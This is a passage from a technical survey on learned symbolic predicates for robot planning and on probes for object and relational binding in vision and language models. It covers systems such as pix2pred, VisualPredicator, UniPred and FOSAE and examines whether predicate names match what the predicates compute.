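In 2022, Liberman, Bonet and Geffner started instead with images that a program had already converted into objects and a few simple relations, such as "left" and "above". Their system learns planning rules whose predicates are grounded in those relations. A person has to supply the basic relations and a way to extract them from an image, but does not have to list the more complex predicates.

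For example, one could define next(a, b) on a grid to mean that a is to the left of b, neither is above the other, and no object in the same row lies between them. In the 8-puzzle, where every square holds a tile or the blank, this is true exactly when b is in the square immediately to the right of a. On a grid with vacant squares, it would also be true of two objects with a gap between them, which a reader could learn from the definition but not from the word "next" alone.

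In *VisualPredicator* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, writes each predicate's definition as a short Python program. Some of these predicates compute their truth values directly from the scene. Others, called derived predicates, compute them only from other predicates, much as the invented predicates of Crespo-Fernández and colleagues do.

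In one simulated task, a robot has to turn on a machine that works only if the two plates of a balance hold equal numbers of blocks. The robot does not know this at the start. The learned predicates include OnPlate(x, y), which is true if block x lies directly on plate y or on another block that is on plate y. Another predicate, BlocksDistributedEvenly, counts the blocks on each of two plates and compares the totals. Anyone who can read the code can see that two empty plates count as even, which is not clear from the name.

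The definitions are built from basic predicates such as DirectlyOn, which a VLM evaluates from a picture. If the VLM misclassifies one block as being on another, OnPlate and BlocksDistributedEvenly can both be wrong, even though their definitions are correct. A readable definition therefore shows how the basic predicates combine, but not how the VLM evaluates them.

### NoObjectsOnTop, from proposal to plan

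A VLM can also propose the basic concepts. Athalye, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Predicates*, use one in pix2pred, a system that plans for a four-legged robot with an arm. For a cleaning task, they photographed six demonstrations from a person's point of view. In four, the person clears an object from a table, picks up an eraser and wipes marks off the table. In the other two, the person tips an object out of a narrow bin and puts it into another bin. People also have to supply a description of each object, named skills the robot can already perform, and the predicates needed to state goals.

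The VLM receives the photographs in order, with the actions and the object descriptions. It then lists statements that may matter, such as that a particular table has no objects on top. Pix2pred replaces the table with a variable to obtain the predicate NoObjectsOnTop(t). It also prompts the VLM for synonyms and antonyms, so that the VLM is less likely to miss a useful concept. In the real-world tasks, the VLM sometimes proposed over 1,000 statements, so Pix2pred limited it to 25 per demonstration.

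The VLM next judges whether each statement is true in each photograph. It can answer "unknown", which counts as false. A search program then adds predicates one at a time, choosing the one that most improves a score for planning on the demonstrations, and stops when the improvement is too small. The search also helps choose between near-synonyms such as NextTo and Touching, since inconsistent labels make it harder to learn good rules. In the cleaning task, it selected six predicates, including NoObjectsOnTop.

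To learn the rules, pix2pred groups actions that use the same skill and change the same predicates. The changes become the rule's effects, and whatever was true before every action in the group becomes a precondition. (In the simulated tasks, 80% of the actions are enough, to allow for labelling errors.) Two of the resulting rules involve NoObjectsOnTop:

| Skill | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
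|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a from the top of table t | the hand is empty, a is on t | the robot holds a, NoObjectsOnTop(t) | the hand is empty, a is on t |
| Wipe table t with a | the robot holds a, a is an eraser, NoObjectsOnTop(t) | t is free of marks | nothing |

Suppose there is a block on the table and an eraser on the floor, and the goal is a table free of marks. Wiping requires NoObjectsOnTop, so the planner looks for an action that makes it true, which is picking up the block. The full plan is to pick up the block, put it in a bin, pick up the eraser and wipe the table. A person can follow this plan and the reason for each step without decoding any pictures.

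However, the first rule is wrong if there are two objects on the table. It makes NoObjectsOnTop true after the robot removes either one, so the plan would have the robot wipe the table with the other still there. The rule fits the four demonstrations that included wiping because the person cleared one object from the table in each. If the robot checks the scene after each action, as it did in some of the real-world trials, the VLM can detect that the table is not clear and the planner can make a new plan. The descriptions of the five test variants don't mention wiping a table with two objects on it.

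The symbol therefore has two meanings. For the VLM, it is a question about the whole table, but for the planner, it becomes true whenever the robot picks up an object from the table. Its name describes the first meaning, so a reader can find the second only in the learned rules.

A derived predicate avoids the error. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models*, present UniPred, which learns a basic predicate for whether a particular toy is on the table. The condition for wiping is then

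∀ toy: not on-table(toy, table)

Here ∀ means "for every". After each step of a plan, the program updates the basic predicate for the toy that moved and recomputes the condition. Removing one of two toys correctly leaves the condition false. In a simulated version of the cleaning task, UniPred solved 93.4% of the test problems, which had three toys, but none without the special treatment of derived predicates.

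*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard et al., 2025) also uses a pretrained model to propose predicates and judge from images whether they are true, but it adds a predicate only when the existing ones can't reconcile the learned rules with what happened when the robot tried its skills. Each added predicate therefore resolves a specific conflict, and there should be fewer for a person to interpret. A badly named predicate can also resolve a conflict, so this criterion doesn't ensure that predicates match their names.

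### How often the truth judgements are wrong

Athalye and colleagues counted a pix2pred trial as successful if the system produced a correct plan. It succeeded in all 15 trials of the real cleaning task, while a VLM that planned directly from images using the same demonstrations succeeded in 11. On a harder task, operating a juicer, pix2pred succeeded in 10 of 15 trials and the direct planner in 5. The researchers inspected the failures and attributed every real-world one to the VLM misjudging a predicate. They do not report how often it misjudged predicates overall, and some errors may not have affected the plan.

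The researchers did find one concept that the VLM could not judge reliably under any name they tried. The juicer needs a cup under each of two valves, and the VLM often failed to recognise whether a cup was in the right place. Renaming the predicate from UnderWasteValve to ReadyToReceiveWaste or WithinWasteRegion did not help, so they marked and labelled the two areas on the table by hand.

Liang and colleagues had similar trouble in a task where some blocks are too heavy to lift. The VLM proposed the sensible predicates IsWood and IsMetal, but could not judge them accurately enough in simulated images. Making the blocks black and white did not solve this, so the researchers eventually used red and green. In another task, the VLM could not reliably tell whether a jug was full, so the researchers supplied that predicate themselves. They do not give an error rate either, but these cases show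 that proposing the right word is sometimes much easier for a VLM than applying it.

Wang and colleagues separated the two abilities more directly. They gave pix2pred the correct predicates and had the VLM judge whether they were true, then replaced some of its judgements with correct ones. The table shows the percentage of test problems with a correct plan in two real-image tasks. In the retrieval task, the robot must move obstacles before putting objects in a box.

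| System | Cleaning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Pix2pred, correct predicates | 33.3 | 18.0 |
| Pix2pred, correct predicates and some correct judgements | 73.3 | 87.3 |
| UniPred | 92.0 | 98.0 |

Correct names were therefore not enough, and fixing only some of the judgements removed most of the failures. These figures come from the designers of a competing system, who used GPT-4o and did not tailor the prompts to the tasks. Athalye and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash in their real-world trials. Both models are older, so newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

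UniPred trains a small network for each predicate, using features that a pretrained vision model extracts from each object's image, and does not query a VLM for truth values when it runs. Wang and colleagues tested two of these networks, each on 100 real images with new objects and backgrounds. The predicate was true in half of the images and false in the other half. After training on artificially varied copies of the original demonstrations, the network for "in the box" was right on 97% of the images and the one for "hand is empty" on 88%. Both were less reliable without the varied copies.

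A planner needs many truth values at once, so even error rates of 3% or 12% compound. If a scene involves ten judgements with independent errors, the chance that all ten are right is 74% at 97% accuracy and 28% at 88%. Some errors do not affect a given plan, and a robot can recover from others by checking the scene again. Even so, in UniPred's trials on a physical robot, the remaining failures came mainly from misjudged predicates in unfamiliar states.

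### Do names help the machine?

UniPred also provides the best comparison with neural predicates learned without names. A language model suggests a predicate and how each action changes it. For example, picking something up should make "hand is empty" false (−1), putting it down should make it true (+1), and wiping should leave it unchanged (0). Let v and v′ be the network's outputs before and after an action, and t the suggested change. When t is 1 or −1, training compares the outputs with these targets:

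v → (1 − t)/2   v′ → (1 + t)/2

For t = −1, the targets are 1 before the action and 0 after it. For t = 0, training only penalises a difference between v and v′. If the network can't fit the suggested pattern, the language model receives a poor score and proposes another pattern.

IVNTR, an earlier system, trains its networks on the same kind of pattern but finds the patterns by searching, without a language model. The table compares the two systems on test problems with more objects than the training problems had.

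| Task | Solved, UniPred | Solved, IVNTR | Learning time, UniPred | Learning time, IVNTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 95.2% | 94.0% | 20 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Blocks | 81.6% | 73.2% | 68 minutes | 216 minutes |
| Tools | 100% | 100% | 196 minutes | 753 minutes |

UniPred learns three to four times as fast as IVNTR, but is clearly more accurate only on Blocks. On the two real-image tasks, the systems were about equally successful once IVNTR used UniPred's method for handling derived predicates.

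Wang and colleagues then removed the names of the actions and known predicates from the language model's prompt. On the three tasks in the table, the average success rate fell only from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took 310 minutes instead of 95. The names therefore helped the system find useful predicates sooner but had little effect on how well the finished predicates worked. Success in planning is thus not evidence that a learned predicate's name is accurate.

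This is because the training targets depend on the pattern of changes, not on the words "hand is empty". A network that detects whether the gripper is open would fit the same pattern if the gripper closes only around objects. When an action should leave a predicate unchanged, the network can return either true or false, as long as it gives the same answer before and after the action. Training may therefore not determine the predicate's truth value for an object that no demonstration moves.

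UniPred's labels are not always readable either. In the cleaning example, the predicate for a toy on the table is P_toy_table_0, which gives only the types of the arguments and a number. The label omits the word "on", though a reader can infer that meaning from the rules.

### What a name tells the reader

Names make some mistakes in the rules easier to find. In the juicer task, pix2pred learned that a container must be plastic before the robot can place it in the waste area. The rule-learning method can turn any condition that happened to hold in the demonstrations into a precondition, which probably explains this one. A person who reads IsPlastic can question the rule immediately, whereas if the predicate were called p7, they would first have to work out what it meant.

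Other names are misleading. In one version of a burger-making task, pix2pred learned a predicate called clear5, which takes the robot as its argument. Picking something up makes clear5 false and putting it down makes clear5 true again, so in the rules it works as "the hand is empty". But a reader might think it means that nothing is on top of the robot, because the supplied predicate Clear means that nothing is on top of an object. In another version of the task, the predicate with the same role is called empty_hands0. The planner can use either name equally well, but a person would need to read the rules to interpret clear5 correctly.

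Reading a predicate's code can show that its name doesn't match what it computes. In VisualPredicator, a code comment describes the predicate EmptyGripper as determining whether the gripper is empty in the image. Without using the image, the code returns true if the robot's fingers are open and false otherwise. If the fingers close without catching anything, EmptyGripper is false even though the gripper is empty. The predicate for gripping a block should also be false then, so under the learned rules the robot could neither pick up a block nor put one down.

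A person can find this error by reading a few lines of Python, but cannot inspect a VLM's judgement that way. VisualPredicator's test for holding a block first checks the robot's fingers and then asks a VLM whether the robot is holding the block. The question is in clear English, but the answer comes from a network with far more weights than FOSAE. FOSAE's anonymous predicates are easier to examine in this respect, because a computer can run one on every pair of tiles in the 8-puzzle, while a VLM cannot be tested on every possible photograph of a gripper.

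Both pix2pred and VisualPredicator prompt the VLM with the previous action and the previous truth values as well as the image, because a single image may not show whether the robot is holding a jug or merely touching it. This improves accuracy, but the answer can then depend on the action's expected effect. For example, one published pix2pred response includes the explanation that a burger patty "remains cooked, as it was cooked before the action". Athalye and colleagues found that wrong earlier values sometimes misled the VLM, and they added a second prompt during training that asks it to check its answers.

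A predicate called "cooked" may therefore partly track earlier answers about the patty instead of its present appearance. The explanation in the response helps to spot this, but it doesn't prove how the model reached its answer, because it is more text from the same model. A more direct test would pair the same photograph with different histories. If the answer changed with the history even though the patty was plainly visible, the predicate would not depend only on what its name describes.

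Few of these papers measure how well predicates' names match their behaviour. Wang and colleagues report accuracy for "in the box" and "hand is empty", but only for those two predicates. The ROSAME experiments evaluate the predicted states as well as the learned rules. Athalye and colleagues traced failed plans to wrong judgements, and Liang and colleagues described particular failures, but neither group reports an error rate for each predicate. Liang and colleagues claim "improved interpretability", but the four questions behind their experiments are about the system's performance on tasks. No experiment with pix2pred, VisualPredicator or UniPred tested whether people could predict a predicate's value from its name.

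Such a test could work like the detection test for SAE labels. People would judge whether a predicate holds in new images, given only its name and arguments. The images should include near misses, such as a closed but empty gripper or a table with one of two objects removed. Disagreement among the people would suggest that the name is vague. If they agreed with each other but not with the system, that would suggest the predicate tracks something other than what its name means.

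## How far results from puzzles and blocks carry over

The robots with named predicates worked from photographs of real tables and cups, while FOSAE's anonymous predicates come from an 8-puzzle and computer-generated pictures of blocks. Asai had already done much of the work on these pictures that photographs would require.

### What the inputs already contain

The five inspected predicates have short descriptions in terms of columns and rows, partly because every column and every row has its own input. The network did not have to learn what a column is, or that a tile's position is separate from its number.

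By Asai's readings, pred₁, pred₂, pred₄ and pred₅ each test three inputs, so a single neuron can compute any of them by adding those inputs and checking whether the sum exceeds 2.5. A single neuron can also compute pred₃, provided a and b are different tiles, by adding the inputs for "a is in row 2" and "b is in row 2", subtracting those for "a is in column 2" and "b is in column 0", and checking whether the result exceeds 1.5. The trained network may not work this way, but all five readings are about as simple as a condition on these features can be. If the inputs were pixels, an equally simple condition would be a threshold on the brightness of three or four pixels, which could rarely be described in everyday terms.

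The block inputs are less prepared than the puzzle inputs. Asai's pictures measure 300 × 200 pixels and show cubes and cylinders of several sizes and colours, each with a metal or rubber surface. The lighting varies slightly, and the cut-out of one block can include part of another. The network must therefore extract colour, shape and material from the pixels. But it also receives the left, right, top and bottom edges of every block's bounding box, rounded to five pixels and encoded as one-hot vectors. It could compute "a rests on b" fairly well from these edges alone, by checking that a's lower edge is near b's upper edge and that the two blocks overlap horizontally. Nobody has published interpretations of the block predicates, so it is unknown whether any of them does this.

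In both domains the network also receives a complete list of objects that never changes in length and contains nothing irrelevant. Shanahan and colleagues deliberately simplified their images too, rejecting an existing set of test pictures partly because it contained shadows and objects that hid one another. To check that PrediNet was not limited to grids, they replaced the central layer of a game-playing agent with it and ran the agent on 57 Atari games. The modified agent did about as well as the original with 69% fewer weights. This is evidence that the design works on richer images, but game scores do not measure whether anyone could read the relations.

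### How much of each world the network saw

Asai's blocks stand in up to three stacks, and each block can be metal or rubber. Three blocks have 60 arrangements and 2³ = 8 combinations of surfaces, which makes 480 states. The number of states grows quickly with the number of blocks. The last column of the table gives the chance that a state left out of training has an arrangement of blocks that appears in no training state, regardless of surfaces. This calculation assumes that Asai picked the training states at random.

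| Blocks | Possible states | States used in training | Share | Chance that an unseen state has a new arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 480 | 432 | 90% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 5,760 | 2,500 | 43% | 0.02% |
| 5 | 80,640 | 4,500 | 5.6% | 17% |

With three blocks, a network could memorise all 60 arrangements and still do well on the 48 states left out of training, because these differ from familiar ones only in which blocks are metal. Four blocks are barely a harder test of whether a network has done more than memorise, although training left out more than half of the states. Memorising arrangements would fail noticeably only with five blocks, in about one unseen state out of six. A network that reconstructs the unseen five-block states accurately must therefore have learned something more general. Asai shows example reconstructions but gives no average error for the unseen states, so it is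 hard to say how accurately FOSAE reconstructs them.

Even the five-block test is easier for the predicates than for the network as a whole, because each predicate receives only two blocks. Block 1 rests directly on block 2 in one-seventh of all arrangements, or about 640 of the 4,500 training states. The rarest placement of any particular pair should still occur in about 11 of those 4,500 states. A predicate could therefore memorise pairs, as it could in the 8-puzzle. None of the shares applies to new objects either, since the counts are for a fixed set of blocks.

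### What the planning tests measured

Asai then gave FOSAE's output to the planner Fast Downward, which solved all 40 puzzle problems, half of them seven random moves from the goal and half fourteen. The planner also solved all 30 problems with three blocks. The block plans were short, averaging 5.7 steps in the hardest group. One plan was to unpolish a red cube, move three blocks and polish a yellow one. Asai checked the block plans by hand and found them correct.

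These results are good, but they do not test whether the code is first-order. As in Latplan's simpler method, the planner received only bit strings and a list of every possible move, with no information about which predicate or objects each bit came from. If one numbered the 480 block states and wrote the 2,592 moves as pairs of numbers, a planner would find equally short plans, though nobody could turn them back into pictures without a lookup table. Success requires only that different states have different codes and that the same state always gets the same code. The second requirement is easy to meet in the puzzle, where the features contain no noise. Latplan's propositional code also solved every problem in a similar test without image noise.

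Asai sensibly supplied every move, because a learned model of the actions would contain errors of its own, and failures could then come from either the code or the model. But five blocks have 518,400 moves, and the planner needed more than 128 GB of memory just to preprocess them, so Asai ran the full test only with three blocks. Some later trials with four also succeeded.

A third of the five-block list, 172,800 entries, consists of moves that change only one block's surface. Two lifted rules, which use variables in place of particular blocks, would replace them all. For any block a with nothing on it, unpolishing changes a from metal to rubber, and polishing changes it from rubber to metal. FOSAE learned no such rules. Its statements concern particular selected objects, and it has no quantified statements, such as "no block is on a", which refers to every block at once. Lifted rules work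 only if a predicate means the same thing for every block, so learning them would have tested the first-order reading in a way that the 70 plans did not. Relational DeepSym's lifted rules, which produced a plan for eight blocks after training with at most four, are better evidence on this point, but its simulator also supplied each block's type and position.

### Finding the objects in a photograph

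Predicates apply to objects, so the scene must first be separated into objects. Asai used an object detector for this, and such detectors usually learn from pictures that people have labelled. Slot attention is the best-known unsupervised alternative. It starts with a small number of vectors called slots, typically seven for photographs. The slots compete for patches of the image, because each patch's weight is divided among them. Each slot then becomes an average of the patches, weighted by its share of each. After a few rounds, each slot should describe one object.

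Programs trained on images with outlined objects separate objects much better than slot methods do. Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, compared the two approaches on synthetic scenes with 11 to 23 objects. They scored the overlap between each true object and the program's best match for it, with 100% being a perfect fit. The best slot method scored 29.9%. HQES, a program trained on 151,000 images with outlines, scored 63.8% without any training on these scenes, and the much more heavily trained SAM scored 69.7%. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that separating objects is largely solved.

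This makes Asai's assumption more reasonable than it was in 2019, but the outlines reflect human decisions about what counts as an object. If they treat a mug and its handle as one object, no predicate can take the handle as an argument, so the system cannot express attached-to(handle, mug). An otherwise unsupervised system would then depend on people for its objects, even if it invented its own relations.

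A good outline also does not guarantee that a slot contains the right information. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) connected eight slot models to language models and asked questions about photographs. Accuracy was 60% to 71%. They also computed a stricter score, which is zero for a wrong answer and otherwise measures how well the slots that most influenced the answer overlap the objects the question is about. The models scored only 11% to 16% on it.

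In the most accurate model, the slots with the most influence on a correct answer overlapped the relevant objects by about 22% on average. The score is about 58% when influence is ignored, so the slots covered the objects moderately well, but the language model often relied on slots other than the ones covering those objects. Part of the gap may come from how Singh and colleagues estimated influence, since a second method gave even lower scores, though it ranked the models similarly. If slots served as the arguments of predicates, a reader who saw that an answer used slot 3 could not safely assume that the answer depended on the object in slot 3.

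### Keeping track of an object over time

Rules about actions require each object to keep its identity over time. When the robot lifts a, on(a, b) becomes false, but this rule makes sense only if a is the same object before and after. Tracking objects was easy in FOSAE's puzzle because every tile carried its number. It is harder with slots, which have no such label and can change order from one frame to the next.

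*Rethinking Temporal Consistency in Video Object-Centric Learning* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods on real videos: one that finds the objects afresh in every frame, and SlotContrast, which carries slots forward. Both were scored on a scale where 0 is a grouping no better than chance and 100 is a perfect one. On single frames they scored about the same, 41.7 and 41.9. When the score also required each object to keep the same slot throughout the video, the frame-by-frame method fell to 12.1 and SlotContrast to 32.1.

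Suppose a system records on(slot 3, slot 5) as true, and the objects are then shuffled at random among the seven slots. The chance that both objects are still in their old slots is 1 in 42. The predicate may still work perfectly, because it returns the same value for the same two vectors wherever they are in the list. But the record would now refer to a different pair, and a planner or a reader would conclude that something had moved.

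Starting each frame from the previous frame's slots is a simple remedy. Li, Zhao and colleagues found that it worked about as well as SlotContrast's learned predictor, with a score of 33.0. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses the same method to keep slots consistent within an episode (one run of a task), but this does not ensure that slot 3 holds the same kind of object in the next episode. Li, Zhao and colleagues' own system instead matches the slots in each frame to the most similar ones in the frame before. It scored 73.7 on one set of synthetic videos but only 30.1 on the real ones, and it cannot recognise an object that disappears behind something and comes back.

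Slots in ordinary video are not yet stable enough to serve as predicate arguments the way numbered tiles do. A system could instead combine a trained segmenter with a tracker, but it would then depend on both to identify each object consistently.

### "Same object" in vision models

Large pretrained models do not receive lists of objects and have no built-in predicates. Researchers have nevertheless looked for relations in their internal vectors, usually with a probe. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract one piece of information from the vectors while the model stays unchanged.

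Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested a relation between two patches of an image, which they call IsSameObject. A vision transformer represents each patch as a vector. For patches with vectors x and y, their most successful probe computes

P(same object) = sigmoid((W₁x) · (W₂y) + b)

where training sets W₁, W₂ and b from images in which people have marked the objects. Apart from the constant b, this is nearly the formula that Relational DeepSym uses for its relations. But DeepSym's relations are part of the network and develop because they help to predict movement, whereas the probe learns to reproduce a relation that the researchers chose.

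Li, Salehi and colleagues also tried a simpler probe, which gives each patch a score, adds the two scores and compares the sum with a threshold. It did clearly worse, for a reason that resembles the swap test for "f(a) and g(b)". If a pair of dog patches and a pair of cat patches both pass the threshold, then at least one pair with a patch from each animal must also pass, because swapping patches between the pairs leaves their combined score unchanged. Adding separate scores therefore cannot express "same", so a good probe has to compare the patches with each other.

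Most pairs of patches belong to different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The comparing probe reached 90.2% on DINOv2-Large, 82.9% on CLIP, which was trained on images with captions, and only 76.3% on MAE, which was trained to fill in missing parts of images. The architecture therefore does not automatically produce the relation. Removing the signal from DINOv2's vectors also made the model worse at other tasks, which suggests that the model uses it.

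The name may still overstate what the probe detects. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) trained similar probes and tested them on pairs of patches from objects of various sizes. For patches of the same object, accuracy fell from 97.5% on the smallest objects to 61.6% on the largest, and the distance between patches explained most of the drop. In one experiment with ordinary photographs, the average probability of "same object" was 0.69 for neighbouring patches of an object and 0.44 for patches more than fifteen apart, so the probe would on average reject a true pair at that distance.

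The probes also confused different objects of the same class. For example, they were 12 to 13 points less accurate at separating two chairs than at separating a chair from a table. Comparing patches by similarity alone produced a gap only about half as large, so similarity does not fully explain the confusion. In many cases, "near each other, or of the same kind" describes the probe's behaviour better than "same object". This is one independent researcher's work and needs repeating, but it shows that a probe can be 90% accurate and still detect a condition other than the one it is named for.

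### Who goes with what in language models

A language model has to keep track of relations in a text. Suppose that, in the text, Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose comes from Austin and lives in Berlin. To answer where Jose lives, the model has to connect Berlin to Jose through the relation "lives in".

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, found a pattern that does this in two small open models, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B. They numbered the people and the relations in each text by order of introduction, so Perm has the pair (1, 2) and Berlin has (2, 2). They then recorded the model's vector at each of these words and looked for directions that predicted the two numbers. Two to five directions predicted them nearly perfectly, and when plotted, the words formed a grid with a cell for each pair.

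A probe can read a pattern that might not affect the model's answers, so Dai and colleagues also changed the vectors. Shifting a person's vector from number 1 towards number 2 made the model favour the second person's answer and lowered the probability of the original answer. Disturbing the vectors along the directions the researchers had found reduced accuracy sharply, while doing so along random directions had little or no effect.

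They also tried the method on texts designed to provoke stereotypes. In one, readers can infer from the cities where people live that a nurse is male and a CEO is female. From the model's vector at "female", they identified the right person 95% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotype and 94% of the time when the facts contradicted it. This was better than the reported average for an earlier method of extracting such statements.

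The relation numbers in the grid have no fixed meaning, although the grid looks like a table of predicates and arguments. Relation 2 means "lives in" in the text about Sean and Jose, but it could mean "designed in" in a text about furniture. The numbers mainly record the order in which relations appeared, although relations with similar meanings also tended to be close together. The directions also differ between subjects, and those learned from one kind of text often predicted poorly on another until Dai and colleagues corrected for the average difference between the vectors. Their texts were artificial, and in a set of real documents they found the pattern only where the text resembled their training examples.

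Other work suggests that this is not the only mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) swapped internal vectors between texts to test how a small model, gemma-2-2b-it, retrieves connected words, and found that it combines position with other cues. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a useful control for such experiments. The researchers average the model's vectors over many questions about the first person in a text, do the same for the second, and use the difference to try to switch the answer. They compute the averages from half of the names and test them on the other half. If the switch works for names left out of the averages, the marker for "first" or "second" is separate from the names.

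Facts that a model remembers from training need to be considered separately from facts in the text it is given. To study remembered facts, researchers have fitted a separate linear formula for each relation. The formula predicts the answer from the subject's vector. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each formula to the subjects of every other relation and found that the formulas extract broad properties. For example, the formulas for a capital city's country and a food's country of origin both extract a general "country of X" property. Someone who had tested the first formula only on capitals would have seen no evidence against calling it "is the capital of", and would have given it that name.

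### What an auditor could learn from each

An auditor (someone who checks a system without relying on its designers' word) would learn different things from a network built around predicates than from a predicate fitted to an existing model.

In FOSAE, the decoder receives only the outputs of the predicates. An auditor therefore has a complete list of the functions involved, though not their meanings. Running all 50 predicates on every pair of different objects in the 8-puzzle takes 259,200 evaluations and would show, for example, whether any of them depends on the tiles' numbers.

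Researchers choose what a fitted predicate should mean before they fit it. Li, Salehi and colleagues decided to look for "same object" and Dai and colleagues for people and relations, so nobody had to guess what the output was supposed to stand for. Researchers can use such a predicate to answer a specific question about a model already in use. If a model's output describes the CEO in a text as a man, a probe can help show whether the model failed to connect "female" with the CEO or made the connection but did not use it.

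The auditor does not know how much of the model's computation the fitted predicate covers. A probe can succeed because the information is present even if the model never uses it, so the auditor also needs interventions like those of Dai and colleagues. If a probe fails to find a relation, that is only weak evidence that the relation is absent, because the model may store it in a form the probe cannot read, or reach the same answer another way. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that models may also rely on surface cues and statistical regularities.

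Building predicates into a larger model does not guarantee the auditor a complete list like FOSAE's. When only some of a language model's attention heads are relational, the rest can carry the same information without passing it through a relation, so the auditor has to examine them like any other part of the model.
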